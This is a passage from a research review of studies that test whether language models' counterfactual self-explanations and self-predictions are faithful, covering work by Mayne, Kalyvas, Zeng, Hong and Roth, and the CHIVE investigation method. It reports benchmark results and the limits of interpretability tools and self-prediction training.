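*d*(*x*, *x′*) = (1/*p*) Σ |*x*ₖ − *x′*ₖ| / rangeₖ,

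where *p* is the number of features and rangeₖ is the difference between the highest and lowest values of feature *k*. The distance between opposite corners of the table is 1.

Mayne and colleagues report three measures. *Validity* is the flip rate over all rows. *Excess distance* is *d*(*x*, *x′*) − *d*(*x*, *x\**), where *x\** is the nearest counterfactual, averaged over valid proposals only. *Exact match* is the share of all rows for which the model gives a nearest counterfactual.

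Suppose a language model made the same decisions as our loan classifier, where incomes range from $0 to $100,000 and savings from $0 to $50,000. For the applicant with an income of $20,000 and no savings, the nearest counterfactual is an income of $30,000, at a distance of ½ × 10/100 = 0.05. If the model proposes $60,000, the distance is 0.2 and the excess is 0.15. If it proposes $28,000, the counterfactual is invalid and is left out of the average excess. A model can therefore have a very small average excess even when most of its counterfactuals are invalid.

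### Too far or not far enough

Mayne and colleagues tested seven models: Gemma 2, Llama 3.3, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. The table shows the average validity for all seven and detailed results for o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering.

| Table | Request | Validity, average of seven models | Validity, o3 | Excess distance, o3 | Exact match, o3 |
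|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | any change | 97% | 100% | 0.16 | 4.3% |
| Income | smallest change | 36% | 50% | 0.02 | 26.2% |
| House prices | any change | 96% | 100% | 0.42 | 0% |
| House prices | smallest change | 20% | 40% | 0.01 | 23.9% |
| Heart disease | any change | 98% | 100% | 0.50 | 0% |
| Heart disease | smallest change | 27% | 32% | 0.02 | 17.5% |

When o3 could make any change, its counterfactuals were always valid, but on the heart disease data they overshot the smallest change needed by half the range of the table. To raise a house's price above $1,500,000, o3 in 46% of cases proposed the largest house in the table, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors.

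When asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little. The average rate of exact matches across all models and tables rose from 2.9% to 14.9%, but no model exceeded 32% on any table. Even these matches may reflect little self-knowledge. On the house prices, DeepSeek-R1 32B produced a valid counterfactual for only 12.8% of rows, yet about nine in ten of those were exact matches. A model that always made a tiny edit would show the same pattern, because such an edit works only for rows next to the boundary.

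A user can detect an edit that was too small by submitting the counterfactual to the model once in a new conversation, because the prediction won't change. An edit that was larger than necessary does change the prediction, so this check doesn't reveal the error.

### What the models get wrong

To test whether the wording of the request caused the failures, Mayne and colleagues had o3 write twenty versions of each request and tried them on Llama 3.3 with the house prices. None produced counterfactuals that were both valid and close. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's answers more random, hardly changed the results either.

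They also tried three other distances, including the two scaled distances that Wachter and colleagues used. When Llama had to make the smallest change, its validity was 12% to 15% with every distance. They describe this as a test on the house prices, but the figures for Gower's distance are identical to Llama's results on the income data, so at least one label must be wrong.

Another possible explanation is that the model has no stable boundary. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects to tests that treat a single run as definitive, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. Mayne and colleagues checked this by asking Llama the income question in 50 different wordings at a high temperature. Its predictions varied only in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of the counterfactuals that originally failed also failed under all 50 wordings. This is good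 evidence that instability wasn't the main problem for Llama on this table. They did not repeat the check for o3, which always runs with some randomness.

Mistakes in arithmetic explain some of the errors, but only for the weaker models. In a separate test, each model had to pick which of four houses was closest to a given house by Gower's distance. The models trained to reason at length were correct in 98% to 100% of trials, and the others in 58% to 72%. But o3, which made no mistakes in this test, failed to find a valid counterfactual for more than half the houses when asked to make the smallest possible change.

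Mayne and colleagues read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning texts from the house-price task. The model compared candidates and calculated their distances correctly, but it never worked out what it would predict for them. It often wrote as if the decision boundary belonged to another model that it couldn't inspect. Mayne and colleagues also tried a six-step plan that required it to predict its own answer for at least five candidates before choosing one. Validity rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and the excess distance also rose slightly.

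Ordinary training may not teach a model about itself, because it rewards predicting text and solving problems but never rewards correctly predicting what the model would answer in another conversation.

### Model size and edits to text

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, reach a more favourable conclusion about large models. They tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, ranging from one billion to over 70 billion parameters. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative and judged whether one sentence follows from another. Each model then had to edit each text as little as possible to change its own decision.

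Kalyvas and colleagues define faithfulness as the flip rate, which rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size, after controlling for the task, the model family and the wording of the request. Going from one billion to 70 billion parameters takes about six doublings, so the flip rate was roughly 70 points higher for the largest models than for the smallest. The trend can't continue for long beyond that, because the flip rate can't exceed 100%.

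Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its results. This is partly because of the models they chose. The smallest had 27 billion parameters, and nearly all seven already had a validity above 90% when they weren't asked for the smallest change. A study that starts with much smaller models has more room to find improvement.

The studies also measure edit size differently. Mayne and colleagues know the nearest counterfactual for every row, so they can tell when a model changes more than it needs to. Kalyvas and colleagues measure how much of the original text is kept, which they say doesn't show that an edit is the smallest possible. Suppose a review calls a film "awful", and replacing that word with "decent" is enough for the model to classify the review as positive. Replacing it with "magnificent" also changes one word but moves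 the review much further past the decision boundary. A large model that habitually overshoots like this would have a high flip rate and still appear to make small edits.

In one version of the experiment, Kalyvas and colleagues asked the model to name the words behind its decision and then edit them. This made the edits smaller and more likely to fall in passages that people had marked as evidence for the correct label, but it lowered the flip rate. The explanations therefore looked better to people but described the model less accurately. Keeping the original classification in the same conversation as the request for a counterfactual gave the highest flip rate in 12 of 20 comparisons.

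Larger models also edited the passages people had marked more often, which Kalyvas and colleagues treat as a strength. But agreement with people is a poor measure of fidelity when a model relies on a shortcut, such as the numerical ratings found in film reviews using MiCE.

### Tests on newer models

Newer models have replaced all seven that Mayne and colleagues tested, and those that Kalyvas and colleagues studied are older still. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. Their benchmark has nine kinds of question about a model's own behaviour, based on problems in mathematics, programming, safety and social bias. In one, the model must say whether a given edit to the prompt would change its answer. In another, it must write an edit that would change its answer, which is the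 same task as proposing a counterfactual.

They run the model several times on the original and edited prompts and compare the most common answers. In one test, they inserted a short misleading statement into a mathematics problem whose correct answer was 623. GPT-5.5 then answered 622 in nine of ten runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten. When asked whether this edit would change their answer, both models replied that it wouldn't.

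Opus 4.7 made a different mistake on a problem about a 360-piece jigsaw puzzle. The question was how many hours two people would need if together they placed six pieces a minute. The prompt also included an instruction to give a smaller number than the calculated one. Opus named that instruction as the part whose removal would change its answer most, but it had ignored the instruction every time and answered one hour, and removing it didn't change the answer. Removing the request for hours changed the answer in all five runs, usually to 60. Opus's wrong explanation still sounds sensible because an instruction to alter the answer ought to matter.

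A raw score can hide such errors, because a model whose answers rarely change can do well by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a predictor that uses only how often each outcome occurs, not the individual question. The difference is the model's *skill*, which is 0 if the model does no better than this predictor. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest skill of the 18 models, averaging 0.147 over all nine kinds of question. On the question about given edits, several of the strongest models had less skill than smaller ones.

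The newer models therefore still make basic mistakes about their own behaviour. However, the benchmark checks only whether a proposed edit works, not how much smaller it could have been, so it doesn't show whether current models still overshoot as o3 did.

### Whether an explanation helps someone predict the model

Language models usually explain themselves in ordinary sentences, for which a flip rate can't be calculated. *Counterfactual simulatability* tests such explanations by showing an observer a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then asking the observer to predict the model's answer to an altered question. If the explanation is faithful, the observer should predict better with it than without it.

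*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a test with 28 volunteers. The volunteers saw yes/no questions about general knowledge, GPT-4's answers, and altered versions of the questions. They predicted GPT-4's answer to each altered version, first without an explanation and then with one. Correct predictions rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

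The volunteers became much more confident but hardly more accurate. Their accuracy rose by two percentage points on 700 questions, which is only about 14 more correct predictions and could be chance. Some of the extra confidence may have come from considering the same question twice. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people understand the model, but acknowledge that the gains were modest and uneven and that the sample was small.

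The volunteers' notes show that an explanation can mislead. In one case, GPT-4 explained an answer about mail carriers by comparing their work with more dangerous jobs. A volunteer inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one. Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that applied directly to the new question.

Hong and Roth also used language models as observers, and the explanations helped these much more. A weaker observer model's accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. Part of this rise may come from the models guessing more often. On one set of yes/no questions, the weaker model was right only 40.5% of the time without explanations, which is worse than chance and suggests that it often declined to answer. The observer models' predictions also matched the volunteers' only about 60% of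 the time, so the models are a poor substitute for people in this test.

The result depends on how the questions are altered. An observer can predict the answer without the explanation if the new question is almost the same as the old one, and the explanation may be irrelevant if the new question is too different. For example, a model might explain that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. If the next question compares a pea with a dollar bill, the observer also needs to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

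Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, avoid this by taking both questions from real data. Each pair describes two patients, employees or other cases that differ in at most two features. With accuracy as the share of correct predictions, they define the *normalized simulatability gain* as

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

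If observers are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%, which means the explanations removed 30% of the observers' errors. A negative gain means the explanations made predictions worse.

They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs, with five language models as observers. The gain was positive for every model and ranged from 11% to 37%. It rose steadily with size within the Qwen 3 family, but closed models showed no clear trend. This fits both earlier findings about size, since very small models explain themselves badly but growth beyond a modest size seems to help little.

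Randomness in the models' answers accounts for only some of the remaining errors. An observer who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have had a gain of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% from the explanations.

Some explanations also mislead observers, even though the average effect is positive. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved. The victims' sex had affected the decision, which the explanation gave observers no reason to expect.

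### CHIVE and unexpected behaviour

These tests start from questions that researchers have prepared. CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) looks for puzzling behaviour in real conversations and then finds out experimentally what causes it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, describe four steps:

1. Run the model being studied on tens of thousands of prompts, with 30 responses to each.
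2. Have an investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, flag unexpected behaviour and write a yes/no question that detects it in a single response.
3. Let the investigator run 5 to 15 experiments. In each one it edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour now occurs.
4. Have an independent judge assess how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

A user asked Gemma 3 to explain some animation code that included a function with two parameters, "max" and "min". The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by the first parameter, rounds down and adds the second. With the values 10 and 2 it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, and in only one of 30 after the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b". Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper"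 and "lower", also caused the mistake, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not. Gemma had evidently relied on the names instead of the arithmetic.

The repeated runs matter because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. With one run of each prompt, a behaviour that occurs half the time would appear to change in half of all experiments, even if the edit had no effect. CHIVE therefore measures how much the behaviour's frequency changes. Karvonen and colleagues then turn each experiment into a claim that the edit changes the frequency by at least 30 percentage points. They label the claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discard the cases in between. They don't treat the investigator's written explanation as proven, because it may be partly wrong even if every experiment is sound.

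The investigator in CHIVE chose to rename two parameters because that edit isolates a possible cause. The edit is small, but CHIVE does not search for the nearest counterfactual, and nobody checked whether a smaller edit would be enough. An investigation costs one to two dollars. The behaviours must be fairly frequent and have a cause that a prompt edit can isolate, so the results may not carry over to behaviour with more diffuse causes.

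### Reading the model's internals

Karvonen and colleagues used the claims to test three tools for reading activations, the internal numbers a network computes as it processes text. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations. A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks it down into labelled features. All three had helped researchers discover behaviours that others had deliberately trained into a model.

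Claude Opus 4.8 read each conversation with Gemma and estimated the probability that a claim was true, with or without access to one of the tools. It was not allowed to run the edit. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Information for the predictor | Score for claims about Gemma 3 |
|---|---|
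| Conversation only | 0.814 |
| Conversation and activation oracle | 0.810 |
| Conversation and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 |
| Conversation and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped. This was also true for a second model and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions much worse. The tools' outputs often mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never that one caused the other. The autoencoder's descriptions included an explicit causal statement for only three of 479 true claims. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tools did better on deliberately trained behaviour because such behaviour leaves concepts in the activations that are absent from the prompt and therefore easy to notice. In natural behaviour, the cause is usually something in the prompt.

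### Training models to predict their own changes

The same experiments can be used to teach a model about itself. Karvonen and colleagues showed Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B their own conversations and trained them to answer yes or no to claims about possible edits. Both models improved substantially on investigations they had not seen, including some from a different source of conversations. Their scores came within 0.03 of those of Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations but had not produced them.

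The training also helped with a kind of question it hadn't covered. Users described a personal conflict and said whether they thought the writer was in the wrong, and the model gave its own verdict. The model was then asked whether its verdict would change if the user's opinion were removed. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered yes. Afterwards, it correctly answered yes in 82% of the cases in which the opinion had mattered and wrongly answered yes in 9% of the others. The larger model had always answered no before training, and afterwards it correctly answered yes in only 11% of the cases in which the opinion had mattered.

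Zeng and colleagues also improved three open models by rewarding correct answers about the models' own behaviour. The training sometimes carried over from one kind of question to another. For example, learning to forecast longer conversations improved two of the models on the standard benchmark but made the third worse.

A model may get better at predicting its own behaviour by learning general facts that any outsider could learn from the same examples, so better predictions don't necessarily mean that it has special access to its own workings. Karvonen and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on identical data about one of them, then repeated the test with data about the other. In both cases, the outsider predicted the model's behaviour as well as the model itself did. Zeng and colleagues also found no consistent advantage for models explaining themselves, and Qwen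 could explain Llama's behaviour better than Llama could.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues do report that models have an advantage in explaining themselves. When they replaced a model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the gain for observers fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. But the other model was explaining its own answer and had never seen how the first one behaves on other questions. The comparison therefore shows that models explain themselves better than a model unfamiliar with their behavior would, but not that they know something an outsider who had studied their behavior couldn't learn.

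Training a model to explain itself can also change the behaviour it is learning to explain. The correct answers in the training data describe the model as it was before training. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change without a hint, a user's framing or a stated role. A penalty kept its other behaviour close to the original, but some answers still shifted. In test cases where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the trained model favoured the explanation that fit the new behaviour in 63% to 82% of cases, depending on the task, although it had only seen explanations of the old behaviour. This effect disappeared when the model was trained without the penalty.

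Guo and colleagues also copied activations from one prompt to another. When a copy changed the model's answer, it tended to change the explanation in the same direction, which suggests that the trained model produces both partly by the same computation. This result is the most direct sign so far that an explanation can depend on the behaviour it describes, but it comes from a narrow task in which the researchers had already chosen the feature to ask about.

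A yes/no forecast is of limited use on its own, because anyone who can name the edit can usually test it. An explanation in which the model names the cause of its behaviour without being given a candidate would be more useful. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to produce such explanations, using ones written by the investigators. On new investigations, the trained models' explanations helped weak observers predict the models' behaviour but misled strong ones, because the explanations included confident, specific counterfactuals that were often wrong.
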